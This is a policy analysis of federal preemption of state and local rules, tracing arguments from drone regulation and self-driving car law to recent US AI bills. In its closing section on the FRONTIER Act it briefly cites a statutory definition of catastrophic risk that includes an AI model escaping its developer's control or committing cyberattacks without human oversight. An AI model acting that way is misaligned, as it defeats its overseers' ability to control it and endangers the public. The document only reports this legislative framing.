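The judge struck down Newton's registration rule because the FAA had said that nobody could add a local registration requirement without its approval, and the city had not asked for approval. He relied on the 2015 fact sheet, which was not a formal rule, but he deferred to it as the agency's reading of its own regulations.

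Young struck down the two rules on permission because of their combined effect. Federal rules generally kept drones below 400 feet, and Newton required someone's consent to fly below 400 feet anywhere in the city. Together these left drones no airspace to use without permission, which Young called a "wholesale ban" that defeated Congress's instruction to bring drones into the national airspace. He struck down the line-of-sight rule because the FAA lets a second person watch the drone in some circumstances and can waive its own rule, while Newton allowed neither.

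The rest of the ordinance stood because Singer had not challenged it, including the bans on surveillance, on invading places where people expect privacy, and on interfering with manned aircraft. Young told Newton that it could redraft the provisions he had struck down. The city appealed but then dropped the case, according to Rupprecht Law's *Michael Singer v. City of Newton*.

Newton's permission rules are good evidence that a local law can block a product entirely, and its line-of-sight rule shows that a town can forbid what a federal agency allows. But existing law was enough for Young to strike them down nine months after the city passed them, without a provision like Section 2152. The ruling didn't bind other courts, so supporters of preemption can reply that a small operator in another town would have to bring its own lawsuit. Young also did not decide how close to the ground federal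 airspace extends, as the Daily Journal's *Local drone law preempted in first of its kind ruling* points out.

Other courts have let narrower restrictions stand. Texas banned drones below 400 feet over prisons and certain infrastructure, and in 2020 a federal judge rejected photographers' claim that federal law preempted the ban. An appeals court agreed in 2023. At least 44 states had drone laws by July 2023, when the FAA updated its fact sheet, according to Jones Day's *FAA Updates Its Stance on Preemption of State and Local Drone Laws* (2023).

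### How long federal permission took

Drones are a test of the claim that uniform federal authority brings speed, because the FAA already had sole power to permit flights. In 2012, Congress told the agency to integrate drones into the national airspace by September 2015. The FAA proposed a rule for small commercial drones in February 2015, and the final version, Part 107, took effect in August 2016. Until then, companies needed individual exemptions.

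In Part 107's first three months, the FAA issued 22,959 drone pilot certificates, and each holder could work anywhere in the country under the same federal rules. Fifty state licensing systems would probably have taken longer to do this. But Part 107 required operators or their observers to keep the drone in sight, which ruled out most deliveries and long inspections unless the FAA granted a waiver.

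The FAA ran a pilot program on more advanced flights from 2017 to 2020 and a follow-up called BEYOND, which ended in 2025. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) reports on a second phase of BEYOND. In 2024 Congress gave the agency four months to propose a general rule for flights beyond the operator's sight, and another 16 months to finish it. The FAA published the proposal, Part 108, in August 2025, almost eleven months late.

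The final rule was due on December 7, 2026. Four days before the deadline, it was still under White House review, which had begun on July 10, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). More than fourteen years after Congress's first instruction, companies still depended on individual approvals. *FAA Clears Skyways Drone for BVLOS Flight to Shell Gulf Platform* (Comoglio, 2026) describes one that the FAA granted in November 2026 for flights from Louisiana to an offshore platform. Local ordinances are unlikely to have been the main obstacle there, because the route is over the sea.

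Some of the delay reflects a hard safety problem. The proposed rule would make some manned aircraft give way to drones if the aircraft do not broadcast their position. The FAA reopened public comments on this part in January 2026, and congressional auditors later found gaps in the agency's planning for avoiding collisions. A faster rule might have been worse. Still, the delay shows that having one national regulator does not guarantee quick permission. When that regulator is slow, no state can let companies start earlier and show whether the flights are safe.

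There is also evidence that the delay pushed work abroad. An Amazon executive told a Senate subcommittee in March 2015 that the FAA had taken so long to approve a test drone that the model was already obsolete, and that the company was testing newer ones in other countries. Amazon was lobbying for looser rules at the time, but its first drone delivery to a customer, in December 2016, was in England. *Decentralizing Drone Regulations in Low-Altitude Airspace* (2020) blames the FAA for putting American companies at a disadvantage to those in permissive countries such as France and New Zealand.

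Zipline, an American company, is a less clear case. Skorup notes that it had made nearly 209,000 commercial deliveries by October 2021, mostly in Rwanda and Ghana. But it began there by carrying blood to hospitals that were hard to reach by road, so it had a strong reason to choose those countries regardless of what the FAA did.

Federal delay does not refute the patchwork argument, because a delivery service can start only when the FAA permits the flights and no valid local law prevents them. Removing local restrictions gains a company little while the FAA withholds permission, but those restrictions may become the main obstacle once the FAA grants it. Part 108 could make them more important, because drones that fly further will cross more towns. The years before Part 108 are therefore weak evidence of what a patchwork of local flight rules would cost companies.

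### Free-market support for local rules

People who favoured light regulation disagreed about who should control low airspace. Two of the Drone Federalism Act's sponsors, Senators Mike Lee and Tom Cotton, were conservative Republicans. In Lee's *Drones and federalism*, they presented state authority as a way to break a federal "regulatory logjam". Snead and Seibler hoped cities would compete for drone businesses and copy the rules that worked.

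Brent Skorup, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, based his argument on property rights. He argued that regular low flights over private land would expose operators and governments to lawsuits, and that courts should presume drones flying over that land below 200 feet are trespassing. He proposed that governments lease drone corridors above public roads, which could open millions of miles of routes that avoid private land.

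Skorup still wanted predictable rules. The Mercatus Center summary of his proposal says the lack of "a clear and uniform rule" was stunting the industry, which is close to what the companies said in 2016. But he thought Congress could make the rules clear by recognising state authority over low airspace, whereas the companies wanted Congress to exclude the states.

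## How were they used for self-driving cars?

A carmaker can sell a new model in the United States without a regulator approving its safety first, whereas flying a drone commercially requires federal permission. Under a 1966 law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, sets standards for vehicles, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. States license drivers, register cars, write traffic laws and regulate insurance. Once NHTSA has a standard for some aspect of a vehicle's performance, any state standard for it must be identical, so states cannot set stricter ones. The law still allows injured people to sue.

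Light (2017), in *Advisory Nonpreemption*, explains why this split made sense for ordinary cars. Carmakers build one model for the whole country, which favours one set of vehicle standards, while each state could regulate drivers separately. Driving software falls into both categories because it is part of the vehicle but does what states license people to do. States may also have different concerns about it. Light observes that cars that cannot drive safely in snow or heavy rain might be "terrific in Nevada but terrible in Maine". But once self-driving cars often cross state lines, differences between state rules could cause accidents.

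NHTSA had no standard for driving software, so the federal limit on state rules did not cover it. A company could sell a self-driving car that had ordinary controls and met the existing standards, and a state could regulate how it drove.

### From Nevada's law to voluntary guidance

In 2011, after lobbying by Google, Nevada passed the first state law on self-driving cars, which required its motor vehicle department to write rules for them. Five years later, Google wanted Congress to act. Urmson (2016), in *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson, Director, Self-Driving Cars, Google*, warned the Senate Commerce Committee of a "growing patchwork of State laws and regulations". Legislators in 23 states had introduced 53 bills in two years. He said that if each state made its own rules, driving across state boundaries would become "an unworkable situation". Executives from General Motors, Lyft and the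 parts maker Delphi took the same position, according to NDTV's *Senators, Google Urge National US Self-Driving Regulations*.

Most of the 53 bills were only proposals, and Urmson acknowledged that the five states with laws had all meant to help the technology. He complained that those laws shared no definitions, licensing systems or expectations of manufacturers. Dealing with such differences takes a company time and money, but he did not describe any two laws that a company could not obey at once. The obstacle he named came from one strict state, California, whose draft regulations excluded fully self-driving cars.

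Senator John Thune, who chaired the committee, had a better example. Roll Call's *Senators Let the Cars Do the Driving* reported that he rode in a test car that switched to self-driving mode only in Virginia, because local law prohibited it in Washington, D.C. A car without a steering wheel could not have made the trip, because no one could have driven it through Washington.

Urmson also complained about federal rules, which were already uniform. NHTSA had agreed in February 2016 that software could count as a car's "driver", but its standards still required mirrors and manual controls that a fully self-driving car did not need. Google believed some of these controls could make the car less safe, because a passenger might interfere with it. Like the drone companies, Google wanted a federal regulator to have more power to approve new designs. Urmson asked Congress to let the transportation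 secretary approve those that were at least as safe as the existing standards required. He also warned of competition from China, Europe and Japan, saying "They're hot on our heels", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Google Asks Senate Committee For Fast-Tracked Rules On Self-Driving Cars*.

NHTSA followed in September with its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016), which asked manufacturers for a safety assessment covering 15 subjects, including cybersecurity, crashworthiness and ethical choices. The assessment was voluntary at first, but Brown (2016) reported that NHTSA planned to make it compulsory and due at least four months before road testing.

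The policy also contained a model for state laws. NHTSA's *Fact Sheet* on that part confirmed that states would keep their traditional responsibilities, including traffic laws and liability. But NHTSA claimed authority over the safety of software in control of a car, reasoning that such software is part of the vehicle rather than a driver, as the law firm Wiley explained in *DOT Releases Federal Automated Vehicle Policy*. Guidance alone could not stop a state that disagreed. Bloomberg Law's *Autonomous Vehicles* predicted that states would challenge federal authority over self-driving cars as they had over drones.

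NHTSA soon put more emphasis on restraint. In testimony for Pennsylvania's state senate in March 2017, NHTSA (2017) called its request for safety assessments an exercise of "regulatory humility" and repeated its aim of avoiding "a patchwork of incompatible laws". That September it replaced the 2016 policy with guidance titled *A Vision for Safety*, which dropped the plan for compulsory assessments. NHTSA also asked states not to turn the guidance into law.

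There was a reasonable case for that request, because NHTSA expected to revise the guidance and a state that copied it into a statute could have locked in an early version. But the request also meant that the main federal guidance on developing these cars safely would not be binding under federal or state law.

### The two bills of 2017

The House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote on September 6, 2017. The bill would have barred states from regulating the "design, construction, or performance" of highly automated vehicles unless their rules were identical to federal safety standards. No federal standard covered driving software, so states would have had none to copy. The bill directed NHTSA to write a rule requiring safety assessments, but states would have lost their power before that rule existed. Light notes that the bill would not have displaced state common law,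 under which injured people sue.

The Senate's version was the AV START Act, which the Commerce Committee approved that October. NHTSA can let each manufacturer sell up to 2,500 cars a year that do not meet federal standards written for human drivers. Both bills would also have raised that cap more than tenfold over several years. Neither covered heavy trucks, which the Teamsters union had lobbied to leave out.

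Supporters argued that human error causes most crashes, so rules that delay self-driving cars lead to more deaths. Urmson had told the Senate that error accounted for 94 percent of accidents and that more than 38,000 Americans had died on the roads in 2015. Those figures indicate how much harm a better driver could prevent, but they aren't evidence that the software of 2017 drove better than people. Carmakers added the patchwork argument and said that uniform standards would also be safer.

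Safety groups objected that Congress would be removing state protections and allowing more exemptions before NHTSA had set a standard for the software. State officials feared that the word "performance" would cover how cars behave in traffic, which states had always regulated. Trial lawyers wanted Congress to stop companies from using arbitration clauses to keep injured passengers out of court, since passengers could give up their right to sue under state law by accepting an app's terms of service.

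A group of Democratic senators shared these concerns and blocked attempts to pass the AV START Act without a full debate. One of them was Dianne Feinstein, who had opposed preemption for drones. The Senate never voted on the bill, and it expired with that Congress in January 2019. Most of these objections concerned what protection people would have once the state rules were gone, rather than uniformity itself.

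### Guidance without preemption

After the bills failed, NHTSA's guidance remained the main federal policy on driving software. Light had already named the approach NHTSA took in 2016 "advisory nonpreemption". Under this approach, a federal agency says in guidance that it has authority over a subject, but it leaves the states free to regulate for now and sets a timetable for reconsidering. The states have a model they can follow, and they know the agency may later override them. Meanwhile, everyone can learn which rules work and who should write them.

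Light argues for this approach because nobody yet knew whether driverless cars would become a local service or a national one, so a permanent division of power might put the wrong level of government in charge. Light considers avoiding that mistake worth a period of legal uncertainty.

According to *The Future of AI Is in the States* (Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023), a new company has to learn each state's rules before it starts and then take extra steps to meet them, and investors may hesitate. But companies can also start in a state with favourable rules and then press other states to copy them.

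Light's case is weaker if the agency never returns to the question, because an arrangement that has lasted ten years is hard to defend as a temporary response to uncertainty. NHTSA last supplemented its 2017 guidance in 2020, and its administrator announced in March 2026 that new guidance would replace it, according to the law firm Covington's review, *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

In *Letting A Hundred Systems Blossom*, Tauber and Jones (2019) argued that NHTSA's flexibility could block lawsuits over the design of self-driving cars, even though the 1966 law preserves the right to sue. Both worked for a law firm that represents manufacturers, and Jones had been NHTSA's chief counsel.

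Tauber and Jones based their argument on Geier v. American Honda (2000), the case in which the Chamber of Commerce filed its brief. The Supreme Court blocked that lawsuit because NHTSA had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices, and a duty to install airbags would have removed that choice. In October 2018 NHTSA said it was considering a research programme to gather data from various self-driving designs on public roads. Tauber and Jones reasoned that under such a programme, variety would serve a federal purpose, and a jury would obstruct that purpose if it punished a company for choosing the wrong design.

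They also argued on practical grounds that one jury might decide a car should stop by itself when it reaches conditions it cannot handle, while another might decide it should let a person take over. A company could then lose a lawsuit whichever design it chose. A jury also sees the person a design injured but not the people it saved. Tauber and Jones called the result of conflicting verdicts a "50-state patchwork", which extended the patchwork argument from statutes to the courts.

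The legal part of this argument has a serious weakness. In Geier, NHTSA had issued a binding standard that gave carmakers the choice, whereas in 2018 it had only said that it was considering a programme. Light points out that in Williamson v. Mazda (2011) the Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit to proceed where the federal standard only set a minimum. In both cases the Court gave weight to NHTSA's own view of whether lawsuits would interfere with its policy, so a company would probably need the agency to say that it wanted a variety of designs for safety reasons. Contradictory verdicts are a real problem, but carmakers already face it with every other part of a car. Because there was no federal standard for driving software, blocking these lawsuits would also have removed one of the few outside checks on it.

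### The SELF DRIVE Act returns

In January 2026, Representatives Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, released a draft of a new SELF DRIVE Act. Latta had also sponsored the 2017 bill. The law firm Sidley's analysis, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), noted that the new act would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles.

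The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), as Latta introduced it in February, centers on a "safety case", a document in which a manufacturer argues, with evidence, that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. The safety case must explain, for example, where the system can operate and how it responds to pedestrians and emergency vehicles. No company could sell a self-driving car without one, and NHTSA would have to turn this requirement into a formal safety standard by the end of September 2027.

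Under the bill, once a manufacturer had developed a safety case, states could not prohibit the sale of its system or demand their own reports of serious crashes. States would keep their powers over traffic laws, registration, inspections and insurance. The bill would also preserve common-law liability, so it does not adopt Tauber and Jones's position.

This is more than the 2017 bill offered, because a federal requirement would replace the state rules. But the manufacturer writes the safety case itself and has to show it to NHTSA only on request, so a document that no regulator had read could end a state's power to ban a system. Brooks (2026), in *Center for Auto Safety testimony for Energy and Commerce*, objected that companies could deploy cars without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities" and that the draft required less crash reporting than NHTSA already did. Supporters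 can answer that carmakers certify ordinary cars in the same way and that NHTSA could still investigate and order recalls. That reply is fair where a detailed standard specifies what the manufacturer must certify, but it is less convincing for software, because the manufacturer would choose many of the tests.

A House subcommittee approved the bill in February by 12 votes to 11. Dingell, who had withdrawn her sponsorship, voted against it, though Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that she still expected the parties to agree on a law. In her opening statement, Dingell (2026) warned that without strong oversight "bad actors and foreign competitors" would exploit gaps in regulation. She used foreign competition to argue for stricter rules, although supporters of preemption usually cite it as a reason for lighter ones.

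Senate Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, argued for a national law. He said Congress's failure to pass one "is no longer neutral—it is unsafe," according to the committee's *Chairman Cruz*. He accused some insurers of opposing national standards because safer roads would reduce their premiums. This may explain some of the opposition, but it does not address Brooks's point about who would check the cars.

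The full House Energy and Commerce Committee did not resolve the dispute. Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions* reported that the committee voted 48 to 1 to approve a broader car-safety bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act. But that bill had no major provisions on self-driving cars.

### NHTSA's framework of 2025 and 2026

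NHTSA has been changing its rules without waiting for Congress. In April 2025 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a framework for automated vehicles that prioritizes safety, innovation and commercial deployment. In the first half of 2026 the agency proposed to exempt cars without manual controls from its standards on gear displays and on wiping and defrosting windscreens. It also proposed to drop the requirement for a hand or foot brake in such cars, without changing the required stopping distances.

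These proposals deal with the obstacles Urmson described in 2016, but they do not set a standard for how well the software drives. NHTSA said that whether a car brakes at the right moment is "an independent question" from the brake standard. Until NHTSA sets a standard for that, the 1966 law gives companies little protection from state rules on driving behaviour.

In June 2026 NHTSA also withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme that the Biden administration had proposed in its last days. Companies' comments suggested that few would take part, and safety advocates thought a voluntary programme would not cover enough. NHTSA has got more use from its standing order, which requires companies to report crashes. According to Covington, such reports and video footage led NHTSA to investigate the self-driving company Avride in May 2026.

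Getting federal permission can still be slow. Zoox, whose vehicles have no manual controls, applied in September 2025 for an exemption that would let it charge for rides. NHTSA had not decided by mid-2026. The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act would give the agency one year to answer such requests.

### Driverless trucks

Long-distance trucks illustrate the patchwork argument better than city taxis because they routinely cross state lines. On May 22, 2026, the House Transportation Committee approved a national framework for self-driving trucks as part of the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year transport bill. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, describe it as a shift away from "the current patchwork of state-by-state regulation".

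The bill would give the Transportation Department two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. It would require a person on board school buses and vehicles carrying hazardous materials. Anyone who drives a truck remotely would need the proper licence and have to work in the United States. The bill would also confirm that existing federal preemption of state laws on commercial vehicle safety covers driverless trucks.

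The committee vote was 62 to 2, compared with 12 to 11 for the SELF DRIVE Act. The margin may have been wider because the truck provisions offered unions and safety groups more in return for preemption. But the same bill contained $580 billion for roads, bridges, transit and rail, so many members would probably have supported it anyway.

The full House had not voted on the bill by early November. In *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, Davis (2026) thought a vote was unlikely before the new Congress began in January. Davis works for an advocacy group that dislikes the bill's approach to transport spending, but he reports that Rick Larsen, the Democrat in line to lead the committee, wants to use the bill as the starting point for negotiations in 2027. In the Senate, Cruz hoped to include self-driving vehicles in his own transport bill, though the Miami Herald reported in mid-2026 that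 his committee had not yet released one.

The states have meanwhile been writing their own rules. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026) reports that the Teamsters in California sued the state's Department of Motor Vehicles over new regulations in August 2026. The industry says that driverless trucks will save lives and ease a shortage of drivers, while critics say they are dangerous and will take jobs. A federal law would move this dispute to Washington without settling it. Guthrie (2026) reports in *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations* that the American Trucking Associations, also in August 2026, backed another bill for uniform rules, the Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act.

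Federal rules, which apply in every state, have been an obstacle for trucks too. In 2024, Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, asked for an exemption from federal rules on warning lights. The regulator refused, and Aurora sued. It dropped the case in October 2025 and received a temporary waiver in January 2026.

### Wording from 2016 that returned in 2026

The arguments about self-driving cars changed little between the Senate Commerce Committee's 2016 hearing, "Hands Off: The Future of Self-Driving Cars", and its February 2026 hearing, "Hit the Road, Mac: The Future of Self-Driving Cars".

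| Subject | Urmson in 2016 | Cruz in 2026, from the Senate Commerce Committee |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | "growing patchwork of State laws and regulations" | "fragmented patchwork of state laws" |
| State borders | Driving across them would be "an unworkable situation" | "AVs can't just stop at Texas' border" |
| Road deaths | More than 38,000 a year, with 94 percent of accidents due to human error | Almost 40,000 a year, with the "vast majority" of crashes due to human error |
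| Foreign rivals | A threat to "national competitiveness" | A threat to "American competitiveness", with China "moving aggressively" |

The main change is in how speakers described the patchwork. Urmson predicted that it would hinder self-driving cars if states continued to act separately. According to the committee's summary of Cruz's speech, "inconsistent and often conflicting" state rules had already slowed adoption. But Cruz did not identify two rules that conflicted.

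Another witness at the same hearing gave a milder account. Farrah (2026), in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah, Chief Executive Officer, Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association*, told senators that 26 states had laws on deploying these vehicles and that many "follow common themes". They authorised driverless cars, made them obey traffic law, and dealt with insurance and the police. He praised the states and hoped more would pass such laws. He argued for a federal law on the grounds that only Washington could set uniform rules for vehicle design and performance, and that China was supporting its own industry. This claim is narrower than Cruz's, and the 1966 division of powers supports it.

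Farrah also asked Congress to make safety cases compulsory, whereas in 2017 NHTSA had treated even a safety assessment as voluntary. A binding federal rule would help the companies, because it is easier to ask states to give up their own rules when a federal one would replace them.

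## How did the arguments enter the debate over AI laws?

Adam Thierer, who had earlier recommended permissionless innovation to governments as a general policy, proposed a national pause on AI rules in 2024. He was by then at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In March, Thierer (2024) told a House committee that the United States had let digital technologies be "born free", citing the Clinton administration's 1997 framework as an example. In June, in testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, Thierer (2024) asked for a "learning period moratorium on burdensome new AI regulations".

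In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, Thierer (2025) explained the idea to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the following April. He would have preferred Congress to preempt state AI rules comprehensively, but he doubted it could agree on a federal framework. A moratorium would avoid that problem. It would give new products "breathing space", especially those from small firms and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use. It would also give lawmakers time to learn which problems needed new rules. Existing laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products would still apply.

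During a pause, lawmakers can learn which harms appear without special rules. But a pause also stops states from testing rules, so nobody learns which ones work. Sarah Light had also argued from the value of learning, but for the opposite policy on self-driving cars, in which federal agencies publish guidance and leave states free to experiment.

### The two precedents

Thierer named two earlier learning periods, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 and the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004. Under the tax law, states lost some possible revenue but kept all their laws on fraud, privacy and safety.

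The 2004 law restricted a federal agency rather than the states. For eight years, it stopped the FAA from writing most rules to protect people on board commercial spacecraft, unless a design or practice had caused or nearly caused serious injury. The FAA still licensed launches to protect people on the ground. Companies had to tell passengers about the risks, and passengers had to consent in writing.

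An AI moratorium would freeze much more than the tax and spaceflight laws did. The tax law did not affect safety rules, and the spaceflight law affected only those that protected people who had chosen to fly. AI rules often protect people who did not choose to use the technology, such as job applicants rejected by a computer program. The precedents still show that Congress can stop one kind of rule and leave the rest of the law in place, and that a temporary ban can last. Congress eventually made the tax ban permanent, and it has extended the spaceflight ban several times, most recently to 2028.

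### The ten-year moratorium

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI and Google both asked for federal preemption of state AI laws in their submissions. On April 1, two days before Thierer sent his comments to the House committee, the podcast *Adam Thierer on the AI Regulatory Landscape* (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, 2025) reviewed what the major AI companies had told the White House.

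The House committee released its own text on a Sunday night in May, as part of a plan to upgrade the Commerce Department's computers. The Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, which supported the text, quotes its main sentence, which would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. In R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*, Thierer said he had not written any of the text but called it "an ambitious approach".

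Thierer had proposed limiting new federal rules as well as state ones, but the House clause applied only to states and localities. The clause would also have blocked the enforcement of AI laws that states had already passed, whereas Thierer had wanted to stop new rules. Its ten-year term was more than three times as long as that of the original internet tax ban.

Supporters justified the moratorium mainly with the patchwork argument. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, Thierer warned of the "Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks", with more than 1,000 AI measures pending across the country.

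That number is a count of bills, most of which never become law. Thierer cited 743 AI bills for 2024 in his comments to the House, about seven times the number of AI laws that states passed that year.

Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, gave the more specific example of two bills under consideration in New York and Illinois. Each bill would have required AI developers to file a different kind of report and undergo regular outside audits. A developer could have obeyed both, but it might have had to pay twice for similar work.

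The clause had exceptions for state laws that made AI easier to deploy and for general laws that treated AI the same way as other systems doing a comparable job. Frazier and Thierer therefore advised states to write technology-neutral laws. They suggested that, instead of passing a law on AI discrimination in lending, a state could strengthen its discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems". But such a law might well have been unenforceable, because the clause also barred states from regulating automated decision systems. It defined these to include any score or recommendation that came from statistical modelling or data analytics and materially influenced a decision.

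Critics called the clause preemption without protection, because no federal rules would replace the state ones. Frazier and Thierer replied that Congress had done the same in the 1990s with the Internet Tax Freedom Act and the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The tax law supports their point, but the Telecommunications Act is a poor example because it came with extensive federal rules on how telephone companies had to deal with competitors. They also cited the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating fares and routes, but the FAA continued to regulate aircraft safety.

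### The Senate vote and the Republican split

Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because such a bill needs only 51 votes in the Senate, while most others need 60 to overcome a filibuster. But every provision in a budget bill must have more than an incidental effect on the federal budget, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws on children's safety and on people's voices and likenesses, unless those laws unduly burdened AI. She soon withdrew her support, saying it still did not protect children and artists well enough. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

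The vote exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. But it shows that supporters could not find 51 senators for a ban without a federal standard.

Tennessee had passed the first law protecting musicians from unauthorised AI copies of their voices, which helps to explain Blackburn's position. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* suggests that such a law might never have been possible under the moratorium. Other Republicans had similar reasons to object. According to Whittaker, in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, Republican states were writing their own rules for technology platforms, many of their members of Congress were reluctant to override those rules, and governors were defending them against the White House. The dispute divided Republicans who wanted a national market with few rules from those who wanted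 states to control what technology companies did to their residents.

Support did not follow party lines exactly either. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, backed the moratorium. When he signed his state's AI law in 2024, he asked Congress for a national approach that would preempt laws like it.

President Trump renewed the effort in November 2025, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Supporters in the House tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill. State politicians from both parties objected (Whitford (2025), in *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states*). James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, called preemption without a federal standard "legislative malpractice". In December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise,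 conceded that the defence bill was not the best place for it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes both defeats to the lack of a meaningful federal standard.

Timing probably mattered too. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found that major preemption laws have usually had support from both parties. The best time for them seems to be after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they are deeply entrenched. In 2025, much of the patchwork of state AI laws still consisted of proposals.

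### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, days after the second defeat. It required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to contest state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" would lose access to money from BEAD, a federal broadband programme, for purposes other than building networks. That summer, Cruz had tried to use broadband money in the same way.

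An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, because the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, which only Congress can pass. A president can tell federal officials how to use powers they already have. The task force can therefore sue a state, but it must persuade a judge that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wrote within days of the order that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the following year of the dispute.

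Under the funding threat, a state that refuses to change its law may lose money, but the law stays in force. Because Congress controls federal spending, the state could ask a court whether the broadband statute allows the condition.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal law against deceptive business practices, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. It said that a law like Colorado's was "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". State laws do give way where they conflict with valid federal ones, but the Commission would have to show that a conflict exists, and Congress has passed no general AI law for Colorado's to conflict with. EPIC told the Commission that it had no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement would not bind a court in any case.

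The clearest test might have come in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's AI law. But Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled. The new version, which Polis signed on May 14, relies mainly on notices to the public. EPIC complained that it removed important safety and testing requirements.

The lawsuits may have sped up that change, so the administration may have achieved something without winning a case. They are probably not the only cause, because Polis had worried about the original law since the day he signed it. As of late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast still listed a court ruling on the task force's or the Commission's theory as something to watch for.

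### The Great American AI Act draft

The White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which offered more regulation than that phrase suggests. The draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

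Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft included federal duties for the companies that train the most capable models. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, these companies would have to publish information about their models, report serious safety incidents, protect employees who raised concerns and submit to checks by independent organisations. The draft also covered workforce training and would have written some existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

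The draft would still have overridden some state protections, including, according to Trahan's office, a California law requiring companies to publish summaries of their training data. One safety group thought the federal duties did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". Jung, who works for TechFreedom, a group that favours light regulation, concluded that preemption would require a compromise between the parties.

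### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned the June draft's section on advanced models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, as *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes. Obernolte introduced the bill on July 23. It defines a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer's duties would increase with its revenue and its spending on AI over the previous three years. Each group of developers in this table would also have the duties of the groups above it.

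| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; undergo a yearly independent audit |
| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a federally licensed organisation to assess its safety measures continuously |

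The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing serious crimes such as cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. If the licensed organisation found that such a disaster was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could then restrict or suspend the model, at first for up to 45 days (Office of Representative Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

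These checks go further than those in the 2026 SELF DRIVE Act, under which a carmaker writes its own safety case and shows it to the regulator only on request. But an AI company would still choose the organisation that assesses it, which gives the assessor a reason to please its client. The bill would have congressional auditors report on this problem every year.

The computing threshold may also become outdated. If better methods let companies train equally capable models with fewer operations, those models would fall outside the law. The Office of Representative Trahan says that federal officials could raise the thresholds by rule, but mentions no power to lower them.

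The bill's preemption clause is much narrower than a ban on state AI laws. States could not impose new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risks. The clause mainly targets California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases and enforce general laws. State attorneys general could also help enforce the federal duties.

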